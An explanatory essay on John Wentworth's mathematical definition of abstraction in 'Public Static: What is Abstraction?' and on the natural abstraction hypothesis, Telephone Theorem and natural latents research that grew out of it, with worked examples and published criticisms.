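# John Wentworth's "Public Static: What is Abstraction?" and the natural abstraction research that followed

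## What was the post trying to explain?

An abstraction is a description that leaves out most of the detail about something but still supports reliable predictions. A street map of New York doesn't show potholes, but a visitor can still use it to plan a walk. People use abstractions all the time in science, programming and ordinary conversation, yet it is hard to say in general what separates a good one from a useless one. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), proposed a mathematical answer in *Public Static: What is Abstraction?*, an essay he posted online on 9 June 2020.

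Since the previous December, Wentworth had been posting *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of research notes towards a theory of abstraction, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the notes were a log of work in progress. In the title, he called this one, which comes near the end, "public" because he meant it to be presentable and "static" because he had more confidence in it. He took the first two sections almost word for word from *What is Abstraction?* (2019), the note that opens the sequence.

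### Why alignment seemed to need a theory of abstraction

Textbook theories of rational choice tend to put the agent outside the world, with a mind large enough to hold every way the world might be. A real agent, human or machine, is inside the world and much smaller than it. Researchers call this situation embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth argued that most of the problems it raises are problems of abstraction. For example, a paper map of New York's streets has no room for the position of every atom, so the mapmaker must leave things out while keeping the map able to predict something. Wentworth offered his claim about abstraction as an intuition and did not try to prove it.

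Among other things, Wentworth wanted a theory to account for models with several levels, such as a model that contains a table, the pieces of wood that make up the table, and the atoms that make up the wood. Someone with such a model should be able to work out the material's strength from its microscopic structure and conclude that the table is safe to sit on, without the levels contradicting one another. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance on how to move between levels.

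Human values also lead to this problem. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that he cares about his pants and windows and trees, and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. To help people, an AI system has to find the things they care about in its own description of the world, which may look nothing like a human's. Wentworth explained the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, later in 2020. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so their values cannot take a complete physical state of the world as input. But people also want others to actually be happy, not just look happy. So the high-level things people care about must refer to something in the world, and it is unclear how to say what. At the time, Wentworth thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

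*Pointing to a Flower* (2020), the note just before *Public Static* in the sequence, has the most concrete version of the puzzle. A computer simulates a garden molecule by molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a programmer must write code that keeps track of that flower. Following the molecules inside the boundary fails because a living flower replaces most of its molecules. Watching the same region of space fails as soon as the flower moves. Searching for whatever looks like the original fails when the flower wilts or a similar one grows next to it. A person has no trouble with any of this, even though nothing in the list of molecules is labelled "flower".

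### Some tools from probability and causality

Wentworth built his answer from standard parts, and a commuter train is enough to introduce them.

A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. For the 8:15 train, it might be 70% on time, 20% ten minutes late and 10% half an hour late.

Suppose Ann and Ben both take that train to the same office and walk from the station separately. If Ann arrives late, Ben probably will too, so her arrival time carries information about his. But if you already know exactly how late the train was, learning when Ann arrived gives you no further information about when Ben did. Their arrival times are *conditionally independent* given the delay, which is written P[Ben | delay, Ann] = P[Ben | delay], where the bar means "given".

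A *causal graph* is a diagram of what influences what. In this example, arrows run from the train's delay to Ann's arrival and to Ben's, but no arrow connects the two arrivals.

An *intervention* forces a variable to take a particular value. If a guard keeps Ann at the door for half an hour, Ann is late, but Ben's chances of being on time have not changed. If you had only seen her arrive late, you would have revised your guess about Ben. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes forced lateness as do(Ann = late) to distinguish it from observed lateness. Interventions matter to Wentworth because an agent that plans has to predict the results of its actions, such as dropping an apple on a table, and a prediction from its reduced model needs to hold for the real apple.

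### Gas, logic gate, tennis, street map

*Public Static* begins with examples, each of which has a detailed *low-level model* of a system, a reduced *high-level model*, and a set of *queries*. The queries are questions about the system whose answers are probabilities.

In the gas example, the low-level model consists of all the molecules, the forces between them, and a probability distribution for what we know about their starting positions and motions. The queries are combinations of large-scale measurements. One of Wentworth's examples is whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume one cubic metre and the temperature 110 kelvin. Such a gas has about 10²⁴ molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. The high-level model has only three numbers: the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container. From those a physicist can calculate the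 pressure very precisely, provided the gas started out near equilibrium.

Wentworth has returned to this case repeatedly. In *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly statements of research strategy, he explains why so little information is enough to predict the gas. Every collision multiplies whatever uncertainty an observer has about the molecules' velocities. After a short time, only the total energy (or, equivalently, the temperature), the number of molecules and the size of the box are useful for prediction, whether the observer is human or superintelligent.

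The logic gate example shows that an abstraction can sometimes fail. A NAND gate is a small circuit with two inputs whose output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. It is made of transistors and wires with continuously varying voltages. An engineer ignores the exact voltages and treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero. Occasionally, noise in the wires produces a wrong output, and the high-level description is then false. The algebraic rule n + n = 2n never fails in this way. Most abstractions outside mathematics and programming are more like the gate, which is why Wentworth states his definition in terms of probabilities.

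The sentence "I am going to play tennis" is also an abstraction. The low-level model is the microscopic state of Wentworth and his surroundings over the next hour or so, and the high-level model is the sentence itself. A friend who hears it learns nothing about the racket, the court or the opponent, but can predict that Wentworth will probably hit a fuzzy ball and not spend the hour on a computer game. Wentworth admits that the queries are hard to specify in this example. He tentatively defines them as all the statements whose probabilities change when the friend hears the sentence.

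For the street map, the low-level model is the physical streets of New York. The queries are about distances and routes, such as whether the Metropolitan Museum is within a mile of the Hudson, or whether the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park starts along Broadway. The high-level model is the map, which leaves out street widths, water mains, building fronts and traffic lights.

A reader commented that the map and the gas seemed to be different kinds of example. The map looks like the city at lower resolution, whereas temperature is a new quantity that does not appear in the list of molecules. Wentworth replied that the lines on the map are also summary statistics of where molecules are, and that the real difference is how much structure survives. The map preserves the spatial layout, while the gas example combines everything into one object. The equations of fluid flow are in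 between, since they treat each of many small cells of space as a separate gas.

Another reader asked what information is thrown away in programming when a "user" record just bundles an email address with a password. Wentworth conceded that, at least on the face of it, none is. He had once counted such bundling as half of what abstraction is, but had come to think that discarding information is what characterizes abstraction, and that bundling is a step that often comes first.

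### Keep what the queries need

All of this leads to a first definition. Start with a low-level model and a set of queries, Q. Construct the high-level model by keeping exactly the information that bears on the queries and discarding the rest. Wentworth's claim is that the result is equivalent to the list of probabilities

P[Q | low-level model],

that is, the probability of each query given everything in the detailed description. "Equivalent" means that either one can be computed from the other.

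An example with two dice shows why the probabilities are the right thing to keep. Someone rolls a red die and a blue die and lets you see only the red one. The only query is whether the total is at least ten. If red shows 1, 2 or 3, the probability is zero. If it shows 4, the blue die must show 6, so the probability is 1/6. For 5 it is 2/6, and for 6 it is 3/6. The red die's six faces therefore give only four different probabilities, and answering this query doesn't require distinguishing between 1, 2 and 3.

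A friend who hears only "the probability is 2/6" can judge the bet exactly as well as you can with the die in front of you, so the probability keeps everything relevant. It also contains nothing that could be removed. If you merged 4 and 5 into one category, the friend would have to answer 1/4 for both, which is wrong in each case. So any summary that loses nothing relevant must keep those cases apart, and anyone who has such a summary can recover the probability from it. Wentworth had proved results of this kind earlier in his notes, and he relies on them here.

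The more queries you want to answer, the less information you can discard. If you also want to know whether the red die shows an even number, you have to keep 2 separate from 1 and 3. If you want to know the exact number on it, you can't discard anything.

In practice, nobody writes out the list of probabilities. For the gas, three numbers replace an enormous table. Real high-level models also tend to contain irrelevant information. For example, a printed map is made of atoms, and their positions don't help anyone find Broadway.

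The definition also sets no limit on the computation needed to get answers from a summary. When Wentworth first published it in December 2019, a reader asked whether a summary would still count if it were encrypted so that extracting an answer meant solving an intractable problem. Wentworth acknowledged that he had in effect assumed unlimited computing power. He expected that a version of probability theory for reasoners with limited computing power would give a similar notion of abstraction and rule out the encrypted summary, but he did not work out that version in the post.

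### Choosing the queries after the fact

Wentworth himself raises a more serious problem. In the tennis and street-map examples, he chose the high-level model first and then defined the queries as whatever that model has information about. He calls this "cheating", and if the definition allows it, anything can serve as a map of anything.

If the only query about New York is whether the number of leaves in Central Park is even, then the minimal high-level model of the city is a single word, "odd" or "even", and by the definition it is a perfect one. The same is true for any other quantity that can be calculated from the low-level model, if that quantity is the only query. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends entirely on the choice of Q, and the definition doesn't help us choose it.

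The gas is a better example, because physicists wanted to know about pressure and temperature long before they had a theory of molecules. But describing the queries as "macroscopic" assumes part of what a theory of abstraction should explain.

One reader of the December version argued that what a summary should keep depends on what you want. The reader gave the example of an arbitrary concept, "ana", which describes any string of DNA that MD5, a standard scrambling function, turns into a prime number. A laboratory could test for this property, but it would matter to almost nobody except someone trying to produce as many such strings as possible. Wentworth granted that the reader's point was technically true but thought it less important than it looks, because some information is useful for a far wider range of purposes than other information. For example, writing DNA as a string of four letters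 is useful to nearly everyone who studies it.

That reply matches the solution he had suggested in the December post, that some large sets of queries all require roughly the same information, as the many possible large-scale measurements of a gas do. He called these "natural abstractions", a phrase that later became the name of a hypothesis. The observation is plausible, and it explains why the leaf-counting map seems silly. But it doesn't identify which questions a particular map can answer. Wentworth had already listed this in 2019 as one requirement for a theory, which would have to let someone watching a cartographer at work say what the finished map will be able to answer.

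Wentworth wanted a rule that someone with only the high-level model could use to know in advance which queries are safe. Checking each query against the low-level model would also work, but anyone who could do that wouldn't need the high-level model. By June 2020 he was looking for a rule based on the distance between things.

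## How does the post define abstraction mathematically?

When Wentworth types "4+3" into Python, the answer on his screen depends on which numbers went into the processor, but the exact voltages inside the processor make no difference to anything more than a few microns away. Similarly, astronomers predicting the Sun's path treat other stars as points. They need to know each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass, but not how its matter is spread out.

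Wentworth first turned this observation into a definition in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, an earlier note in the sequence. The note gives the example of a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. To plan the Los Angeles end, a driver needs to know which highway they will arrive on and roughly when, and can ignore their route through the Bay Area.

### A summary for things far away

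The definition in *Public Static* has three ingredients. X is the thing to summarize, Y is something far away, and Z stands for the variables in between, through which X and Y interact. Wentworth assumes that Z is noisy, so most of the detail about X disappears before it can affect Y. A summary f(X) is good enough if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

for every Y that is not part of X or Z. In other words, someone who knows only the summary can predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail of X. This gives Wentworth the rule he wanted for choosing queries. Anyone with the high-level model can safely ask about whatever is far away.

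A made-up circuit with two wires shows how the condition works. Wire 1 is at 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.0 volts, each with probability 0.25. Its summary is a single bit, "low" for the first two voltages and "high" for the other two. A faulty gate reads the bit and flips it 10% of the time. Wire 2, on the far side of the chip, then takes one of the two voltages that match the gate's output, with equal probability. If wire 1 is at 1.0 volts, the gate's output is high with probability 0.9, and wire 2 is then at 0.9 volts half of the time:

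P[wire 2 = 0.9 | wire 1 = 1.0] = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If you know only that bit 1 is high, the calculation is the same and the answer is again 0.45. The same is true for every other pair of voltages, so the bit is a good summary of wire 1 for predicting wire 2.

If a third wire right next to wire 1 copies its exact voltage, and wire 1 is at 1.0 volts, then wire 3 is certainly at 1.0 volts too. Someone who knows only the bit would give that a probability of 0.5, so the bit is a bad summary for predicting wire 3, and wire 3 has to count as nearby. Wentworth leaves open how to decide what is nearby. It could depend on distance in space or time, or on the causal graph. Critics have objected that the results depend on how you choose the variables.

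The condition also doesn't require a summary to be small. Keeping everything, f(X) = X, always satisfies it. To get the smallest summary, you can reuse the argument from the dice and merge values of X that give the same probabilities for Y. In the circuit, this merges 0 with 0.1 and 0.9 with 1.0, which leaves exactly the bit. Wentworth suggested this step in the earlier note. Whether a small summary exists depends on how much detail gets through Z. Wentworth thinks that very little usually does, but this is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the definition.

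Sometimes a nearby variable determines which details matter. For example, a program might return one of two numbers depending on a third. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth chose to average over the nearby variables, so a summary of the first number keeps only what is still relevant afterwards, rather than every detail that could matter in some case. Similarly, when he thinks about one wire in a processor, he is happy to average over the likely voltages of its neighbours.

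One reader of *Public Static* questioned the word "noisy". A brick wall stops what is behind it from affecting the light that enters your eyes, but the reader found it odd to call the wall noisier than air, when the obvious difference is that it is opaque. The reader agreed that the equation works either way, but thought the distinction between noise and opacity might matter when applying it to the real world.

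The two-wire circuit supports the reader's point. Even a gate that never flipped the bit would hide the difference between 0.9 and 1.0 volts, because it responds only to whether the voltage is high or low. The random flips instead make the bit itself less informative about wire 2. So noise is only one way detail can disappear.

### Many variables at once

A chip has a huge number of wires, so Wentworth applies the same condition to many variables at once. Call the low-level variables X₁, X₂, and so on, and their summaries H₁ = f₁(X₁), H₂ = f₂(X₂), and so on. (Wentworth writes X^L and X^H.) Each variable has a set of nearby variables. Two groups of variables are far apart if they share no members and no variable in either is near a variable in the other. For any two such groups, the summaries of one must predict the other as well as the full details do.

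This has to be checked for groups of variables together, not just for pairs. Imagine a distant lamp that is on exactly when wires A and B are both at the higher voltage for their bit or both at the lower one. If the exact voltages are random, you can't work out anything about the lamp from either voltage alone. But you can work out for certain whether it is on from both, so the two bits are not a good summary of the two voltages.

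Wentworth shows that the condition on groups leads to a simple formula. Pick any k variables such that no two are close together. Then

P[X₁, …, Xₖ, H₁, …, Hₖ] = P[H₁, …, Hₖ] × P[X₁ | H₁] × … × P[Xₖ | Hₖ].

The first factor on the right captures all the dependence between the variables. Each of the other factors gives the distribution of one variable conditional on its own summary. So the low-level variables are conditionally independent given their summaries, just as Ann's and Ben's arrival times are independent given the train's delay.

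For example, the formula gives a probability of 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1125 that wire 1 is at 1.0 volts and wire 2 is at 0.9. The 0.45 is the probability that both bits are high (0.5 × 0.9), and each 0.5 is the probability that a wire has the given voltage when its bit is high. Calculating directly from the voltages gives the same result, 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. The formula fails for wire 1 and its neighbour wire 3, which copies it. It gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 that both are at 1.0 volts, but the true probability is 0.25.

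Wentworth has found this version the most useful starting point for his own thinking. One reader compared it to encapsulation in software design, where programmers hide the inner workings of one component from the others. The reader added that real abstractions would satisfy the formula only approximately. Wentworth also expects the exact voltages on a real chip to be only "roughly independent" given the bits.

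Another limitation of the formula is that each summary must cover a fixed set of low-level variables. Wentworth had run into this problem with fluids in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, an earlier note in the sequence. You can describe a fluid by following every particle or by recording the mass and momentum at each point in space. The two descriptions contain the same information. But a fluid model has a summary for each small cell of space, and particles drift from cell to cell, so only the second description gives each cell a fixed set of variables. The same problem arises with the flower in the simulated garden.

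### Why the formula follows

The proof, in an appendix to *Public Static*, starts from two facts. Each summary depends only on its own low-level variable, and the summaries of one group predict any far-apart group as well as the details do.

From these two facts, Wentworth derives a lemma: when predicting variables that are far away, you can replace any low-level variable you know with its summary without changing the prediction. For example, knowing that wire 1 is at 1.0 volts and knowing that bit 1 is high lead to the same prediction about wire 2. The lemma follows directly from the two facts if you know only low-level variables, but it takes an extra step with Bayes' rule if you know some voltages and some bits.

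Wentworth then adds the variables one at a time. In the circuit, wire 1 comes first. Its bit is high with probability 0.5, and if it is high, the wire is at 1.0 volts with probability 0.5. For wire 2, by the lemma, we need only wire 1's bit, not its voltage. If bit 1 is high, bit 2 is high with probability 0.9, and if bit 2 is high, wire 2 is at 0.9 volts with probability 0.5.

You can calculate that last number without bit 1 because of the lemma. Bit 2 predicts bit 1 just as well as wire 2's voltage does, so once you know bit 2, the voltage and bit 1 carry no further information about each other.

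A third variable would be predicted the same way, using only the first two summaries. Each step contributes a factor P[Xᵢ | Hᵢ] and a factor for the new summary given the earlier ones. The summary factors multiply to P[H₁, …, Hₖ], and multiplying this by the P[Xᵢ | Hᵢ] factors gives the formula.

### Observing a wire and forcing it

The definitions so far cover only what someone can infer by observing. If you see wire 2 at 0.9 volts, the probability that wire 1 is at 1.0 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. But if you connect wire 2 to a power supply and force it to 0.9 volts, the probability for wire 1 stays at 0.25, because the influence runs only from wire 1 to wire 2. The high-level model also has to predict the effects of interventions like this correctly.

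The strong form of Wentworth's causal definition requires every low-level intervention to match its high-level counterpart. For two far-apart variables, this means that

P[X₂, H₂ | do(X₁ = x)] = P[H₂ | do(H₁ = f₁(x))] × P[X₂ | H₂]

for every value x. On the left, you force the low-level variable to a particular value and see what happens. On the right, you force its summary to the corresponding value in the high-level model, and then fill in the details of X₂ as before. The circuit passes for all four normal voltages. For example, forcing wire 1 to 1.0 volts gives wire 2 a 0.45 chance of being at 0.9, and so does forcing bit 1 to be high.

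But forcing wire 1 to 5 volts, which never happens in normal use, would destroy the gate. The high-level model counts 5 volts as high, so it would still predict 0.45 for wire 2, which would be dead. The bit therefore fails as a summary under the strong form, even though it works perfectly in normal use. Wentworth's own example is a fluid model in which someone pushes all the molecules in one cell of space into a corner, after which nobody expects the usual equations to work. He concludes that the strong form is normal in mathematics and programming but too demanding for many real-world abstractions.

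In the weak form, you choose only the value of the summary, and the low-level state is drawn at random from the states compatible with it. Forcing bit 1 high means setting wire 1 to 0.9 or 1.0 volts with equal probability. The draw never produces 5 volts, so the circuit passes the weak form. For the fluid, a draw that puts every molecule in one corner is possible but extraordinarily unlikely. Wentworth also allows draws from a completely different distribution, for example to represent a machine that carries out the intervention. He says all these versions have similar implications, though some are stronger than others, and leaves the details to another post.

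The weak form gives no guarantee against someone who deliberately picks an unusual state. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* had already raised a related worry about row hammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of computer memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. Programmers can normally ignore the electric charges in a memory chip, but the attacker looks for the rare cases in which they can't.

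### Programs and algebra

In mathematics and programming, there are usually no variables between X and the rest of the system. Wentworth treats this "exact abstraction" as the special case in which Z is empty, so the summary has to contain everything about X that matters to anything outside it. For example, the rest of a program depends on a function's inputs and outputs but not on its internal variables. In algebra, a theorem that follows from the group axioms holds for every group, whether its elements are numbers or rotations of a square.

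These cases are typically deterministic, so nearly all the constraints come from interventions. For example, a function that sorts a list must return the right output for any list someone gives it, but it can use any sorting method.

A reader asked whether hiding information is different from ignoring it. A function that sets a password hides its steps from the code that calls it, whereas someone counting users ignores their email addresses. Wentworth suggested that information is hidden when you draw the boundary around X and let only a summary of X out, and ignored when you draw it around Y and let only that summary in.

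### The academic theory of causal abstraction

Researchers in causal inference were already working on a similar problem. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, required that intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing give the same probabilities as summarizing first and then intervening in the reduced model. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease. LDL cholesterol raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can have the same effect on the total and opposite effects on the heart. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that even unrelated models can pass if the permitted interventions are few enough, and proposed a series of stricter definitions. Reviewing their paper in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth first used the fluid model as an example of their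 kind of abstraction. He later found that it didn't meet their definition, which he concluded applied to fewer cases than he had thought. These theories don't use distance. They test a summary that someone has already proposed, whereas Wentworth's definition also gives a reason to expect certain summaries to work.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) says the field still has no agreed definition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extended the theory to summaries like total cholesterol by treating a high-level intervention as a random draw from the matching low-level ones, much like Wentworth's weak form. Others use the theory to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a foundation for such research. But *The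 Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one of its experiments, language models whose weights were still random matched an algorithm perfectly.

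## How did the definition lead to the natural abstraction hypothesis?

Under the 2020 definition, a summary is good if it predicts distant things as well as the full details do. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a small, good summary exists, and even if one does, a mind could ignore it and divide up the world in some other way.

In April 2021, Wentworth conjectured that neither problem arises in practice. He called this the natural abstraction hypothesis and split it into three claims in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first, *abstractability*, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions (roughly, the number of numbers needed to write it down) than the system. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third,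 *convergence*, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The abstractability claim uses the 2020 definition and adds that the summaries are small. The other two claims are new, since the mathematics in *Public Static* doesn't involve human concepts or compare different minds.

Wentworth's main argument for abstractability is that science works. An early scientist studying a sled on a slope might suspect that the weather, the phase of the moon or a curse affects its speed. In practice, controlling about a dozen variables out of billions is enough to get the same speed every time. Wentworth later argued in slides that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. The argument supports abstractability well but convergence less strongly, because two minds might each rely on a different dozen variables.

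Several readers doubted convergence for that reason. People have nearly identical brains, yet one reader pointed out that traditional Polynesian navigators and modern sailors have great difficulty understanding each other's ways of describing a voyage. Wentworth answered that minds don't all need to use the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, has no concept of it. But he expected natural abstractions to be separate from one another, so that two people wouldn't have slightly different concepts of snow. That would explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples. He admitted that he didn't know exactly which minds the claim covers, which makes it hard to say what would refute it.

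If all three claims are true, an advanced AI system will probably have concepts of trees, windows and people that closely match ours, and researchers will be able to specify those concepts precisely. That would solve much of the pointers problem. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, describes an especially lucky case in which human values are themselves natural abstractions. Aligning an AI system would then mainly mean directing it at a concept it already had. Even then, a system could understand human values without pursuing them. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may first have to get AI systems to use human concepts at all.

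### The Telephone Theorem

To test the hypothesis, Wentworth needed a way to compute which information about a system is still relevant far away. Doing this directly means averaging over every possible state of everything in between, which is infeasible for a realistic system. In August 2021 he published *The Telephone Theorem*, which narrows the search for this information. The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

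According to the theorem, information about the original message is either perfectly conserved or lost in the long run. Information here means *mutual information*, which measures how many bits you learn about one thing by observing another. Each player hears only the previous player, so the information about the original message can stay the same or fall from one message to the next, but it can't rise. It also can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some limit, and once it is close to that limit, each further step loses almost nothing.

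For example, suppose the original message is a random bit, and each relay flips it 10% of the time. The bit matches the original with probability 0.9 after one relay, 0.82 after two, and about 0.554 after ten, which is hardly better than guessing. The mutual information between the relayed bit and the original falls from 0.53 bits after one relay to about 0.008 bits after ten. If the message also includes a second bit that every relay copies exactly, no information about that bit is lost, however many relays there are.

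Wentworth also worked out what perfectly conserved information has to look like. If nothing gets lost between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁, then someone who hears either message must assign the same probabilities to the possible originals. Write fₙ for the function that turns the nth message into those probabilities. Then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*, a quantity that is always equal in the two messages. In the example, it is the second bit. Finding such constraints means solving equations, which is often difficult but much easier than averaging over everything in between.

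In physical systems, the messages are layers of the world. If you measure a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the layers are those of the air between you and the toaster. For the gas in a box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and the conserved quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

The constraints only have to become exact in the limit, which leaves a loophole. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match a third, with a small random error each time, and throw the original away. Then you cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, but the errors increasingly cancel out in the average of all the strings. Even after endless rounds, you can learn as much about the original length from the average as from a single imperfect copy. Information can therefore survive noise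 if there are enough copies of it, and this idea became central to Wentworth's later definitions.

Leon Lang, one of the three critics, wrote what he called an uncharitable summary in a comment on the theorem. As he read it, the theorem amounts to two facts: the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ are all you need to keep from Mₙ to predict M₀, and you can't go on losing information forever. He considered the first a tautology. He also noticed a gap between the theorem and Wentworth's interpretation of it. The theorem concerns what information increasingly distant layers carry about one fixed thing. The 2020 definition requires a summary of one thing that predicts *everything* far away, and the theorem doesn't show how much you can discard and still predict many different distant things.

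### Was abstractability proven?

In a September 2021 project update, Wentworth wrote of abstractability, "I think this claim is now basically proven." His caveats included that the proofs had to hold up and that nobody had yet dealt with the "dimension" of the summary.

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem doesn't show that the summary is low-dimensional, which is the part of the claim that matters. The relay example supports their objection. If every relay copies a million random bits exactly, all million survive and the theorem holds, but the summary is no smaller than the original message. The critics agreed with Wentworth that something about our universe prevents most systems from behaving like that. But the evidence for this comes from examples like the gas and the sled, and the theorem adds little to it.

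Wentworth replied that he had been a bit overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice, but he now thought this was arguably false in general.

The critics' other main objection was that the theorem describes only what happens at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out the information about it before it can reach another galaxy. Most of the abstractions people care about are also relevant nearby but lost at very large distances.

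The two-wire circuit has the same problem. Its gate flips the bit 10% of the time, so a long row of such gates is equivalent to the chain of relays, and the bit on wire 1 disappears in the limit. But you need that bit to predict wire 2. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

### Redundant information and minimal latents

By then, Wentworth had changed his definition. The Telephone Theorem requires you to choose a sequence of layers, and different layers can give different summaries. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he started instead from information that you can recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, you can work out a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal, but you can't work out one atom's velocity from the atoms on the other side of the gear.

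To make this precise, he used a procedure called *resampling*, which discards one variable's value and draws a new value from its probability distribution given all the other variables. The procedure then repeats this with another variable, and keeps going. Redundant information is the information about the original values that remains in the final ones.

Suppose three cards are either all red or all black, and each has its own random number. If you throw away the first card and redraw it, the other two determine its colour but give no information about its number. Only the colour is redundant, so it stays the same after you have redrawn every card this way, while the numbers are all replaced.

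Wentworth argued that the summaries from the Telephone Theorem are always functions of this redundant information, whichever layers you choose. He said he expected the proofs to contain "subtle errors", and he later told Chan and his co-authors that the proof sketch for the first theorem in the post was incorrect.

Resampling also doesn't solve the problem of infinite distance. In the circuit, if you redraw wire 1 given wire 2, the new bit on wire 1 has a 10% chance of differing from the bit on wire 2. If you then redraw wire 2 given wire 1, its new bit has a 10% chance of differing from the one on wire 1. As in the chain of relays, after enough rounds nothing about the original bit is left.

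In December 2022, Wentworth proposed another definition, based on *latent variables*, which you don't observe directly but use to explain what you do observe, such as the bias of a die. A *minimal latent* is the smallest variable that makes all the parts of a system independent of one another. "Smallest" means that any other variable that makes them independent contains all of the minimal latent's information about the system.

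The cards show why a minimal latent can contain only redundant information. If you know the second and third cards, only one card is unknown, so there is no dependence left to explain. That pair is therefore a variable that makes all three cards independent, and the minimal latent can't contain any information about the cards that the pair lacks, such as the number on the first card. The same argument for the other pairs rules out the other numbers, which leaves only the colour. Chan and colleagues found this argument plausible but wanted a proper proof.

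Around the same time, Wentworth gave up on a related idea. Even if the summary of a chair is small, it may take a lot of information to describe how the chair's details vary given that summary. For 100 patches of wood that can each be in 10 states, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth had hoped to show that the details follow a *maximum-entropy distribution*, the most spread-out distribution compatible with a few known averages. The bell curve is one, and you need only its mean and variance to write it down.

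He planned to use his generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a few numbers capture all the information a large system contains about some unknown quantity, and each variable in the system interacts directly with only a few others, then most of the variables must have distributions of this simple kind. Chan and his co-authors wrote out a formal proof of the generalization. But to apply it to abstractions, Wentworth also needed to show that the system still has few direct interactions once you know the redundant information, and his proof of that step failed. He told the critics there was an 80% chance that the statement he had tried to prove was false.

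### Natural latents

Since 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked mostly with *natural latents*, which combine the two ideas. A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, the parts of the system are independent of one another.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent from any one of the parts.

The temperature of a gas is a natural latent for chunks of the gas that aren't too close together. You can measure it in any chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no information about the molecules in another. Two parts of a system have an exact natural latent only if some quantity is always equal in both and the parts are otherwise independent. That equality is the deterministic constraint from the Telephone Theorem, but without the infinite chain.

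The conditions don't have to hold exactly. If you measure how far each one fails in bits, the theorems bound the resulting error in bits too. Natural latents are therefore the first of Wentworth's reformulations to handle finite distances properly.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) used the definition to prove a result about translating between minds. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but they may explain those predictions with different concepts. Each concept satisfies mediation, so it fully accounts for how the two parts are related. The result is about when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever concept Bob uses.

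Alice can be sure that Bob's concept determines hers exactly when hers is a natural latent. Bob's concept accounts for everything the two parts of the world have in common. If Alice can work out her concept from either part alone, then it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's concept must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use the entire first part as his concept, since this trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's concept then has to be a function of the first part. Bob could also use the second part, so her concept has to be a function of that too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's concept.

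In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and seeing one batch leaves her only 0.058 bits uncertain, on average, about the result of the other. The two batches are independent given the bias. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is at most about 0.12 bits uncertain about Carol's result.

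In the two-wire circuit, the bit on wire 1 satisfies mediation perfectly but fails redundancy. The two voltages are independent once you know the bit, and you can read it exactly from wire 1. But wire 2 matches it only 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. So the bit is a good summary by the 2020 definition but a poor natural latent. If Alice uses the bit on wire 1 as her concept and Bob uses the bit on wire 2, they make identical predictions about the voltages but disagree one time in ten about whether the bit is "high". If the gate flipped the bit only 0.1% of the time, the uncertainty would drop to 0.011 bits, and either bit would be a good natural latent.

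This is the clearest result so far in favour of convergence, but it relies on demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and that choice can matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side, left or right. Either particle's position tells you the side, so the side is redundant. But you can describe the same particles equally well by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then only the centre of mass tells you the side. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives every mind a strong reason to divide the world by place.

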